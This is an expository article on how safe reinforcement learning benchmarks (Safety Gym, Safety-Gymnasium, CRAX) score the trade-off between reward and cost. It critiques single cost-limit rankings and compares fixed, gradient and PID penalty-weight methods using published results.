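# Trade-off frontiers and single scores in reporting safe reinforcement learning results

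## What safe learning benchmarks measure

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error and must keep harmful events, such as collisions, rare. Researchers do most of this work in simulation and compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with separate scores for reward (doing the task) and cost (unsafe events). Higher reward usually comes with higher cost, because a robot that takes the shortest route reaches more goals but also hits more obstacles. It is therefore often unclear which of two trained robots did better, since one may have the higher reward and the other the lower cost.

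Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark built to run fast on graphics processors, give a typical case. In their Point Goal task a simulated robot drives from goal to goal across a floor dotted with hazard zones. They call a method safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25, and among the safe methods the one with the highest reward wins. Four of their eight results on the easiest level were these:

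| Method | Cost | Return (total reward) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | 10.2 | 27.1 | safe |
| PPOLag | 24.9 | 34.3 | safe, and the winner |
| FOCOPS | 25.1 | 37.2 | unsafe |
| PPO | 100.4 | 36.6 | unsafe |

PPO is a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, PPOLag adjusts that rate during training until the average cost meets the limit, and FOCOPS restricts each learning update so that expected cost stays within the limit.

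FOCOPS had a return 2.9 higher than the winner's but lost because its cost was 0.1 over the limit. That excess is within the noise, since each figure comes from ten training runs and the uncertainty on this task is around 5 percent, or a bit more than one unit of cost either way. In a shorter set of runs that Tomilin and colleagues made while checking their settings, FOCOPS had a return of 36.8 and a cost of 24.8, which would have made it safe and put it first among the methods at their default settings.

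PPOCost raises a harder problem, which more training runs would not settle. Its cost was less than half that of the winner, PPOLag. PPOLag earned 7.2 more return but incurred 14.7 more cost, or about half a point of return for each extra unit of cost. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether a unit of cost stands for a scuffed bumper or an injured person, which the table doesn't show. The ranking rule applies the same trade-off in either case, ignoring differences in cost below 25 and allowing no amount of return to make up for a cost above 25.

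Two papers from November 2026 still report results this way. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* prints in bold the highest reward achieved within the cost threshold. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* follows the standard protocol for learning from recorded data, under which a policy counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit.

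### The constrained problem

The agent is the learning program. At each time step it observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, and the world enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. Training adjusts the network, and researchers then evaluate the final policy. An episode is a single run of the task. *Return* is the total task reward in an episode, averaged over episodes. *Cost* is the total of unsafe events in an episode, counted separately from reward and also averaged over episodes unless stated otherwise.

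Most of the field writes the problem down as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained version, which papers usually trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, adds a cost function and a number d, the *cost limit*. The agent should then find the policy π that solves

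maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces. A policy whose measured cost is at or below d is *feasible*. (CRAX's test is strict, so a cost of exactly 25 fails there. Little hangs on this.) With several kinds of unsafe event there can be several cost functions, each with its own limit, though the benchmarks here mostly fold everything into one.

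Theoretical treatments tend to add a discount factor, which makes later rewards and costs count for less. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem this way, as do Tomilin and colleagues, who then report undiscounted sums as an estimate of the discounted quantities. Results tables nearly always give undiscounted sums, so the reported numbers are closely related to the quantities in the theory but not identical to them.

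The constraint limits only the average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 units in the tenth averages 25 per episode, so it satisfies a limit of 25.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released the Safety Gym benchmark. They describe the constraint threshold as a hyperparameter that a human selects, and their software deliberately leaves it open.

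Ray and colleagues argue for a limit on cost rather than a penalty subtracted from the reward, because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that safety requirements generally saturate, meaning that once a requirement is met, lowering cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. If that is right, PPOCost should get no credit for its cost of 10.2, and the ranking rule is correct.

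The argument that safety saturates at the limit is good when the limit comes from a real requirement, such as the torque a joint can bear. It is much weaker for the limits in benchmark tables. Ray and colleagues list d = 25 among their experimental settings, and later work has varied it freely. On tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium suite, Ji and colleagues use 25 and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses 10. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically set the limit for each task to suit its difficulty. Its experiments show why, since with a uniform limit of 20, returns on two of the harder tasks fell to near zero for every method tested. Adjusting the limit is a sensible way to keep a benchmark informative, but a limit chosen to separate methods is not evidence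 of where safety saturates.

### A robot among hazards

Most examples in this literature use the Goal task in Safety Gym. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It earns a small reward for each bit of progress towards a green goal circle and a bonus for entering it, after which the circle moves to a new random place. The robot uses simulated lidar to sense roughly where the goal and the obstacles are. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route.

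The floor also has hazards, flat circles that the robot should stay out of. The robot can drive across them without slowing down, and that is often the quickest way to the goal. Each time step inside a hazard adds one unit of cost, and other steps add none. Two unsafe contacts in the same step still add only one unit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its total cost can range from 0 to 1,000, and a limit of 25 allows the robot to spend an average of 2.5 percent of its time inside hazards.

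Safety Gym has two other tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box, and two other robots, a car and a four-legged walker. Its other dangers include fragile vases, solid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. It has 18 environments with constraints in all, half of them densely packed with dangers. For each training run, Ray and colleagues record the average return, the average cost and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. Because the cost rate covers the whole training run, two identical finished policies can have very different cost rates.

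Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite after the software link to its physics simulator lost support in 2021. They kept the Goal task and added others, including velocity tasks, in which a walking or running robot incurs one unit of cost for each step above a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe learning in continuous control. The Goal task in their own suite, CRAX, descends from it, but the cost is small at the edge of a hazard and rises towards the centre. A cost of 25 in CRAX therefore does not correspond to 25 steps in a hazard, and scores from the two suites are not comparable.

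The amount of return an agent gives up for safety varies across these tasks, and is sometimes very small. In one Point Goal episode plotted by Tomilin and colleagues, PPO cuts straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO, a method that switches to reducing cost whenever cost is over the limit, steers around most of them and still reaches 31. The loss is larger in the velocity tasks, where Ji and colleagues found that a cost-aware version of PPO reduced cost by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent. In CRAX's easiest Humanoid Height task, where a walking figure has to keep its head down, plain PPO won the safety comparison even though it ignores cost, because it had the highest return of all and its final cost of 20.2 was below the limit of 25.

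### Operating points, dominance and the frontier

A trained policy's *operating point* is the pair (cost, return) it reaches. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, better policies lie higher and further left.

Some policies can be compared without deciding how bad an unsafe event is. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and better on at least one. The idea comes from research on problems with several objectives, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines it in nearly the same words. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) both define the Pareto front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The *trade-off frontier* is the Pareto front for return and cost among the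 operating points of the available policies.

Published results show how far dominance gets. On the first constrained level of the Goal task with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues report nine methods. Written as (cost, return), PCPO reached (20.48, 18.79) and RCPO reached (24.66, 13.90). Both are feasible at a limit of 25, and RCPO is worse on both counts, so anyone who wants more return and less cost should prefer the PCPO policy. The same test removes three more methods. Five remain:

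- CUP at (18.15, 11.99)
- PCPO at (20.48, 18.79)
- TRPO-Lag at (22.87, 18.99)
- CPO at (27.44, 20.52)
- PPO, with no constraint, at (48.20, 26.32)

Among these five algorithms, higher return always comes with higher cost, so none dominates another. TRPO-Lag has the highest return within the cost limit of 25, with 0.20 more return than PCPO and 2.39 more cost. The highest return would belong to PCPO under a limit of 22 and to CPO under a limit of 28.

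The definition refers to "available" policies, which in experiments means the policies that somebody has trained. Each task also has a best possible frontier over every policy that could exist, but nobody knows where it lies for these benchmarks. The experimental frontier can move whenever somebody trains another policy, and a policy on it may be a poor one that is there only because nobody has trained a better one yet.

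*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) connects this picture to the constrained problem. Solving the problem for a given cost limit d selects the frontier point at that limit. The slope of the frontier there is the extra return gained per additional unit of permitted cost. Tightening the limit slightly therefore reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat.

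### A method is a family of policies

So far each method has appeared as a single point, as it does in results tables. This is misleading because each setting of a method produces a different policy.

The cost limit is the most obvious setting that affects the trade-off between return and cost. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost followed the limit in every task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return considerably more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. In methods that subtract a weighted cost from the return, the penalty weight has a similar effect, and Spoor and colleagues treat each fixed weight as producing its own point on the trade-off curve. According to *SHAPO* (2026), the trade-off that such a method reaches depends even on the initial penalty weight.

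Methods given the same cost limit can finish at very different costs. In the experiment with a uniform limit of 20 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, RLSF finished the Goal task with a cost of 8.20 and a return of 5.78, while PPO-BT finished with a cost of 26.97 and a return of 24.26. With only one point per method, readers cannot tell whether RLSF is a weak learner or a decent one that ended up far too cautious.

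Changing a method's cost limit does not always trace out a trade-off curve. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tried this with a PPO-based method on a simulated racing task and found that a tighter limit only increased the violation. Those runs used a single random seed and a million steps, so they are weak evidence about the method, but they are a reason not to assume that a curve exists between two untested settings.

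A small example with invented numbers illustrates the geometry. Two methods, A and B, each run at three settings, from cautious to reckless, and each entry is an operating point written as (cost, return).

| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (5, 10) | (10, 12) |
| Middle | (15, 16) | (25, 21) |
| Reckless | (30, 20) | (60, 26) |

B's middle point, (25, 21), dominates A's reckless point, (30, 20), because its cost is five units lower and its return is one unit higher.

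The other five points form the frontier of the pooled set. In order of cost, they are (5, 10), (10, 12), (15, 16), (25, 21) and (60, 26). Return rises with cost throughout, so none of these points is at least as good as another on both measures. Two belong to A and three to B.

Neither method dominates the other. No setting of B matches A's (5, 10) or (15, 16) on both cost and return, and no setting of A matches any of B's three points. A paper that reported A at its middle setting and B at its reckless one would show costs of 15 and 60, so A would look safer. With A at its reckless setting and B at its cautious one, the costs would be 30 and 10, and B would look safer, although neither algorithm had changed.

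## Ranking methods at a single cost limit

Researchers could make either method A or method B from the invented example look safer by choosing which settings to report. Announcing a cost limit in advance removes some of that freedom, because every method then has the same target cost. Most researchers in the field compare methods this way, following a procedure that goes back to the 2019 Safety Gym paper.

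### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. PPO and TRPO ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian (called PPOLag in CRAX) and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty for it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at every update so that the next policy should stay within the cost limit. The three cost-aware algorithms had a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot, Doggo, for 100 million.

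Ray and colleagues then compare trained agents by two rules:

1. Any agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it, whatever their returns.
2. Between two agents within the limit that trained for equally long, one ranks above the other if it dominates on return and cost rate.

The second rule uses cost rate instead of final cost, so that harm done during training counts. Final cost only determines whether an agent meets the cost limit. Many pairs of agents that meet it stay unranked, because one may have the higher return and the other the lower cost rate. Ray and colleagues offer these as common rules that guided their own discussion, and add that other rules will suit other situations.

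Returns on a pushing task and a driving task are on different scales, so averaging them needs a common unit. Ray and colleagues use the results of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

J_r, J_c and ρ are the agent's return, final cost and cost rate, d is the cost limit, and ε, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO earns a return of 20 at a cost of 75, and another agent earns 15 at a cost of 35. With a limit of 25, the second agent has a normalised return of 15/20, or 0.75, and a normalised violation of (35 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 0.2. Its violation would be 0 whether its cost was 25 or 5.

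The violation formula gives a score of 0 to a run that ends slightly under the limit, so that run cannot cancel out one that ends slightly over. A method whose cost stays close to 25 therefore gets a small positive average, which is why Ray and colleagues ask only that an algorithm's average violation be within noise of zero. The formula also fails on any task where PPO is already within the limit, because the denominator is then one millionth and an agent one unit over the limit scores a violation of a million. PPO's cost was over 25 on the Safety Gym tasks, but it is not on some CRAX tasks.

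### Results, and the robot that did not walk

These are the averages over all 18 environments and over the six with the Doggo robot:

| Algorithm | Return (all) | Violation (all) | Cost rate (all) | Return (Doggo) | Violation (Doggo) | Cost rate (Doggo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 | 1.029 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |
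| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |

Across all tasks, CPO kept 78 percent of PPO's return and 59 percent of PPO's excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian kept 24 percent of the return and under 3 percent of the excess cost. The first rule ranks both Lagrangian methods above CPO. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly, and they attribute this to approximation errors in its updates.

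That verdict depends on the limit being a real boundary. Someone who regards 25 as a rough target could see the same figures as two different compromises between return and cost, with CPO earning more than three times the return. On the Point tasks, CPO matched PPO's return (1.005) with about a third of its excess cost (0.353). This is a clear improvement over PPO, but the ranking does not reflect it because the rule does not order agents over the limit.

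On the Doggo tasks, an algorithm can also count as nearly safe because its robot never learned to walk and so seldom reaches a hazard. Unconstrained PPO taught the robot to walk and earned high returns, but PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021. The second rule doesn't correct for this, because an agent that stays put has a very low cost rate, and another agent can dominate it only with a cost rate at least as low. TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more return than PPO-Lagrangian on Doggo but had a higher cost rate, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

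Ray and colleagues write that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion and that the problem needs more research. But the 18-environment average combines zero returns on the Doggo tasks with returns of 0.348 on the Point tasks and 0.373 on the Car tasks, so a reader who sees only the 0.24 would not know that the return was zero on a third of the tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the comparison between the two Lagrangian methods. Neither dominates over all 18 environments. On the six that Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with less computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a return of 0.565 against the other method's 0.38 and a cost rate only 0.001 lower (0.322 against 0.323).

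Each of these results rests on only three training runs per environment. When Tomilin and colleagues measured the noise on their own tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent either side of the mean with three runs and about 22 percent with five. Averages over many tasks are less noisy, but a gap of 0.001 is still too small to show that one method is better than another.

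Ray and colleagues also tuned their algorithms by hand, and they warn against treating the results as the best each algorithm can do. Tomilin and colleagues' results on the Point Push task in CRAX support this warning. When they lowered the setting that restricts how far PPO can change its policy in one update, PPOLag's return rose from 25.3 to 81.2 while its cost stayed near 25. The change took PPOLag from half of FOCOPS's return to well above it. The setting has nothing to do with safety, so a ranking of safe methods can depend on how well the ordinary learning algorithm underneath was tuned.

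### The argument for a limit

A method gets no credit under the rule for reducing cost below the limit, which fits the argument that safety saturates there. Ray and colleagues also prefer constraints to multi-objective learning, in which the agent treats safety as one more quantity to optimise, for this reason. They write that the cost limit marks the saturation point and has "no standard equivalent in the multi-objective formulation".

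Multi-objective reinforcement learning had a near equivalent of the cost limit. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ranks a driving agent's objectives by priority and clips the value of each at a threshold. If two actions both reach the threshold on the first objective, the next objective decides between them. The idea goes back to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998. When there are only two objectives and one is constrained, this approach is nearly the same as constrained reinforcement learning, and *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many algorithms for constrained problems then apply readily.

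So the formal difference is small, and the practical disagreement is about whether anyone can name the right cost limit in advance. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) argues that often nobody can. For example, it is hard to know before training how much motor effort a robot will need for a task. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* goes further and recommends multi-objective agents as suitable for handling safety constraints. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still divides earlier work into methods that add safety to the list of objectives and methods that impose it as a constraint.

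Saturation also justifies only part of the ranking rule. It implies that a cost of 5 is no better than a cost of 25, but not that a method with a cost of 26 should rank below one with a cost of 25 whatever their returns. A score with no penalty up to the limit and a moderate penalty per unit above it would be equally consistent with saturation. The normalised violation in the Safety Gym protocol has this shape, but the first ranking rule uses it only as a pass-or-fail test.

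There is also some tension with the second rule. Cost rate counts every unit of cost, even from episodes within the limit, and Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If so, reducing cost from 25 to 5 does reduce risk, and the saturation point must be below 25. One could reply that harm during training and harm after deployment call for different standards, but they do not make that argument.

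### How later benchmarks use the rule

Ji and colleagues kept the limit of 25 for every algorithm in Safety-Gymnasium and simplified the scoring. They divide return by PPO's return, as before, but divide cost by the limit, so a policy at the limit scores 1.00 and one at half the limit scores 0.50. In their results table, green marks the highest return among the policies within the limit, regardless of cost rate. Since feasible policies are now ranked by return alone, there is nearly always a winner.

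Under a single cost limit, the top-ranked method sometimes has a much lower return than methods that exceed the limit. On the first Goal level with the Car robot, TRPO-Lag earned a return of 27.49, but its cost of 27.28 was 9 percent over the limit. RCPO, another Lagrangian method, ranks first with a return of 18.49 and a cost of 21.45. On the first Button level with the Point robot, seven of the eight cost-aware methods were over the limit, with returns between 2.18 and 7.13. CPPO-PID, the only one within the limit, ranks first with a return of −0.12, which means it made no progress on the task.

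Results for Doggo had not improved much by 2023. On its second Goal level, all eight cost-aware methods were well within the limit, but the highest return among them was 0.28, compared with 42.04 for PPO.

Dividing by PPO's return can also distort an average over tasks when PPO does badly. On the first Push level with the Point robot, PPO's return was only 0.82 and RCPO's was 4.35, so RCPO's normalised return is 5.30. That one figure would outweigh several ordinary results in the average.

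CRAX, released in June 2026, summarizes results under the rule with two numbers. Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels, which gave 24 comparisons. "Wins" is the number of comparisons in which an algorithm had the highest return among the algorithms with a cost below 25. "Safe%" is the percentage of comparisons in which the algorithm's cost was below 25.

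| Algorithm | Wins (of 24) | Safe% |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96 |
| PPO | 2 | 12 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25 |

P3O increases its penalty on cost for as long as the policy is over the limit. PPOPID is a version of PPOLag that adjusts the penalty more steadily, and PPOSauté shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. Tomilin and colleagues judge P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods overall, but find that no method is best on every task. PPOLag was the safest, and the only method within the limit on every task at the two harder levels, but it seldom earned high returns. When agents had to learn from camera images, they earned less and struggled more to stay within the limit, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful. The benchmark is fast enough that the full evaluation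 takes two weeks on one graphics processor, while Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same work would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

Having two columns helps because a good safety record no longer obscures low returns. Each column still has the weakness seen with Doggo. FOCOPS was safe in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but nine of those were on Spider Lift, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity, three walking tasks that it barely learned. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, its return was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O. One of P3O's eight wins was on the hardest level of Spider Lift, where its return was 0.1 and every other safe method's was 0.0. PPO's two wins were on tasks where the cost limit was too loose to matter.

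Safe% also counts all violations equally, whatever their size. At the middle difficulty level, PPOPID was safe on only half the tasks, but its four failures exceeded the limit by only 0.2 to 1.5 units. PPO's cost on Humanoid Velocity at the same level was 1,245, which also counts as one failure.

### The cliff at the limit

In the invented example, method B's middle setting has a cost of 25 and a return of 21. At a cost limit of 25, this setting is feasible and B ranks above method A. At a limit of 24, the setting is infeasible, so B's best return falls to 12 and A ranks first with 16. A one-unit change in the limit can therefore change a method's score abruptly and reverse the ranking, even when the methods themselves are unchanged.

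Most constrained methods bring their costs close to the limit, because unused cost usually means lost return. This makes the sharp cutoff between safe and unsafe matter more. On the easiest Point Goal task in CRAX, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all had costs between 24.8 and 25.2, a spread well within the noise, so whether each one counted as safe was close to random.

The same thing happened in the tuning experiment on Point Push. With the better setting, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O had returns of 81.2, 81.4 and 82.1 at costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9. Only PPOLag, with the lowest return of the three, was safe.

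Enough results lie this close to the limit to affect the overall standings. In four of the 24 CRAX comparisons, a method had a higher return than the winner but lost because its cost exceeded the limit by less than two units. FOCOPS lost two of these comparisons and CRPO lost the other two. If they had won all four, P3O would still lead, but with seven wins instead of eight, while FOCOPS would stay at six and CRPO would rise from three to five.

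Below the limit, this rule encourages recklessness. If a method's cost rises from 5 to 24 and it gains some return, that counts as an improvement, although the method now causes almost five times as many unsafe events. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPOLag with SACLag, which applies the same kind of penalty to a different learning algorithm. PPOLag had the higher return on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, but it used most of the cost limit of 25, while SACLag's costs were 5.4 and 0.4. PPOLag's lead on those tasks may therefore come entirely from less cautious behaviour.

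### Why 25

Ray and colleagues did not derive their cost limit of 25 from any safety requirement. They applied it to every robot and both difficulty levels, although the second level is much more crowded with hazards. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return fell from 0.354 on the first level to 0.126 on the second.

Later benchmarks used the same number in tasks where it means something different. In CRAX, the limit is 25 per episode whether the episode lasts 200 steps, as in the reaching task, or 2,000, as in Point Push, so the reaching task allows ten times as much cost per step. The unit of cost also varies by task. It reflects time above a speed limit, the depth of a foot inside a hazard zone, or the height of a robot's body above an imaginary ceiling.

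Repeated use has made the cost limit of 25 look like a property of the tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "native" cost limit of Safety-Gymnasium. The paper first checks whether each method meets the limit, then compares rewards among those that do.

Other researchers have chosen different limits. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that extends Safety Gym to drones, robot arms and other machines, set the target cost to zero for every method because the goal was no violations. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching it. A pass-or-fail rule at zero would have excluded most of the results, and the paper instead reports return, cost and cost rate as fractions of unconstrained TRPO's scores. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) also started with a limit of zero on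 some tasks, then raised it to 0.1 after finding that failures became rare but performance suffered.

A shared convention is still useful because it lets readers compare results across papers, but it does not establish how much harm is acceptable. Ray and colleagues open their paper with the example of robots that should never injure the people they work with, which would require a limit of zero.

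## Tracing the trade-off by varying the penalty weight

Testing a method at a single cost limit gives only one point on its trade-off between return and cost. Researchers can find more points by varying the *penalty weight* λ, which multiplies cost before it is subtracted from return during training. The policies trained with different weights together approximate the trade-off frontier, although they can miss parts of it.

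### How Lagrangian training works

Lagrangian methods fold the cost limit into the quantity that training maximises. For a policy π with return J_r(π) and cost J_c(π), and a cost limit d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, writes the training problem as

max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)].

The inner minimum enforces the limit. If a policy's cost is above d, increasing λ lowers L without bound, so that policy can never be the best one. If its cost is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The best policy is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, as in the constrained problem.

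Algorithms work in the opposite order, training a policy against a fixed λ and then adjusting λ. During training the term λd is constant, so the policy is trained to maximise J_r − λJ_c. Any ordinary learning algorithm can do this if it receives r − λc as its reward at each step, and PPOCost works this way. Suppose one policy has a return of 20 and a cost of 10, and another has a return of 24 and a cost of 20. With λ = 0.5 they score 15 and 14, so training favours the first, but with λ = 0.3 they score 17 and 18, so it favours the second.

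Each fixed weight thus leads to one operating point, and for some weight that point may sit right at the cost limit. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, warn that finding this weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because there is no simple relation between the weight and the cost of the final policy. Most Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the weight during training. The simplest way is the gradient rule:

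new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.035, a cost of 35 raises the weight by 0.35 and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.175.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain why this rule tends to overshoot. The weight is in effect a running total of past violations. When cost falls to the limit, the total is still high, so the agent keeps getting more cautious. The weight then falls until it is too low, and cost rises sharply again. On a button-pressing task with the Doggo robot, Stooke and colleagues saw cost and weight swing up and down throughout training.

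Their remedy comes from control engineering, where PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers are a standard tool:

λ = max(0, K_P ξ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here ξ is the current excess of cost over the limit, I is the running total of the excess, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. Each K value sets the strength of its term. The K_P term responds to a violation immediately, and the K_D term responds when cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. On the same Doggo task, PID control damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

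PPOLag updates λ with the gradient rule and PPOPID with the PID rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the gradient and PID rules have the form of special cases of this controller. For a given policy, L is a straight line in λ, so solving for the best λ exactly makes λ jump between zero and its maximum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule that avoids these jumps.

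### Measured curves on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues (last revised March 2026) measured the trade-off directly on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The Point robot performs four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). The other four are velocity tasks named after their simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant).

For each task, the researchers trained a Lagrangian version of PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights from 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, using ten random seeds per weight. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and its return and cost are averages over the last 5 percent of training. They also trained agents with three ways of setting the weight at two cost limits per task. The 2,480 runs took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine.

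Plotting return against cost gives one curve per task. Spoor and colleagues use its slope to measure how restrictive a limit is, with a steeper curve meaning a more restrictive limit. They single out three shapes:

- On Circle, return rises steeply until cost reaches about 20, and then barely rises.
- On Button, the curve is close to a straight line, so each unit of cost brings about the same return.
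- On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The same numerical limit can therefore be demanding on one task and undemanding on another. But a slope also depends on units. Returns on the velocity tasks run into the thousands, which makes their curves steeper than those of the navigation tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the velocity tasks have more restrictive constraints, but dividing every reward by 1,000 would flatten the curves without changing the robots' behaviour. Slopes are better suited to comparing limits within one task. Spoor and colleagues also caution that a steep region is not necessarily harder to learn.

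The weight needed to hit a given cost limit varied widely. For a limit of 25, the chosen weight was 0.73 on Push and 4.33 on Button. For a limit of 10 on Button, it was 7.95.

Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost signal to the same size as the reward signal before combining them. A weight of 1 therefore means that the two signals influence the policy equally, not that one unit of cost offsets one unit of return. This makes weights easier to compare between tasks. But the rescaling factor changes during training, so a run with a "fixed" weight does not trade return against cost at a constant rate, and its final policy need not be the best one for any such rate.

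### Fixed and automatic weights compared

Spoor and colleagues then tested whether the automatic rules do as well as a good fixed weight. For each task and limit, they used the measured curve to find the fixed weight whose cost matched the limit, then compared it with the gradient and PID rules. Each entry below gives an operating point as (cost, return), and the winner is the feasible method with the highest return.

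| Task | Limit | Fixed weight | Gradient rule | PID rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | (3.91, 43.42) | (9.61, 42.43) | (4.10, 41.30) | fixed |
| Circle | 25 | (4.75, 45.16) | (19.94, 41.80) | (23.37, 46.10) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | (8.49, 5.80) | (9.06, 6.62) | (27.47, 22.34) | gradient |
| Goal | 25 | (25.48, 23.80) | (25.52, 22.83) | (30.84, 24.73) | none |
| Button | 10 | (11.39, 0.28) | (7.78, 0.47) | (15.56, 3.83) | gradient |
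| Button | 25 | (14.11, 3.79) | (26.73, 5.59) | (24.85, 5.41) | PID |
| Push | 10 | (11.88, 0.88) | (8.88, 0.59) | (10.68, 1.98) | gradient |
| Push | 25 | (28.05, 4.96) | (25.35, 4.38) | (20.36, 5.49) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | (6.3, 1292) | (24.5, 1683) | (26.6, 1444) | gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | (429, 1980) | (358, 1683) | (347, 1713) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | (3.0, 2669) | (22.6, 3128) | (29.8, 3132) | gradient |
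| Walker2d | 400 | (410, 4334) | (382, 3400) | (418, 4089) | gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | (4.8, 2862) | (22.3, 2746) | (16.8, 2965) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | (284, 4089) | (315, 2940) | (387, 3366) | fixed |
| Ant | 25 | (0.5, −2602) | (27.8, 3387) | (18.6, 3332) | PID |
| Ant | 400 | (506, 4023) | (323, 2727) | (377, 2204) | gradient |

The gradient rule wins seven of the 16 comparisons, the PID rule six and the fixed weight two. Only Walker2d has the same winner at both limits. Testing each task at only one limit could have made either automatic rule look like the better one, depending on the limits used.

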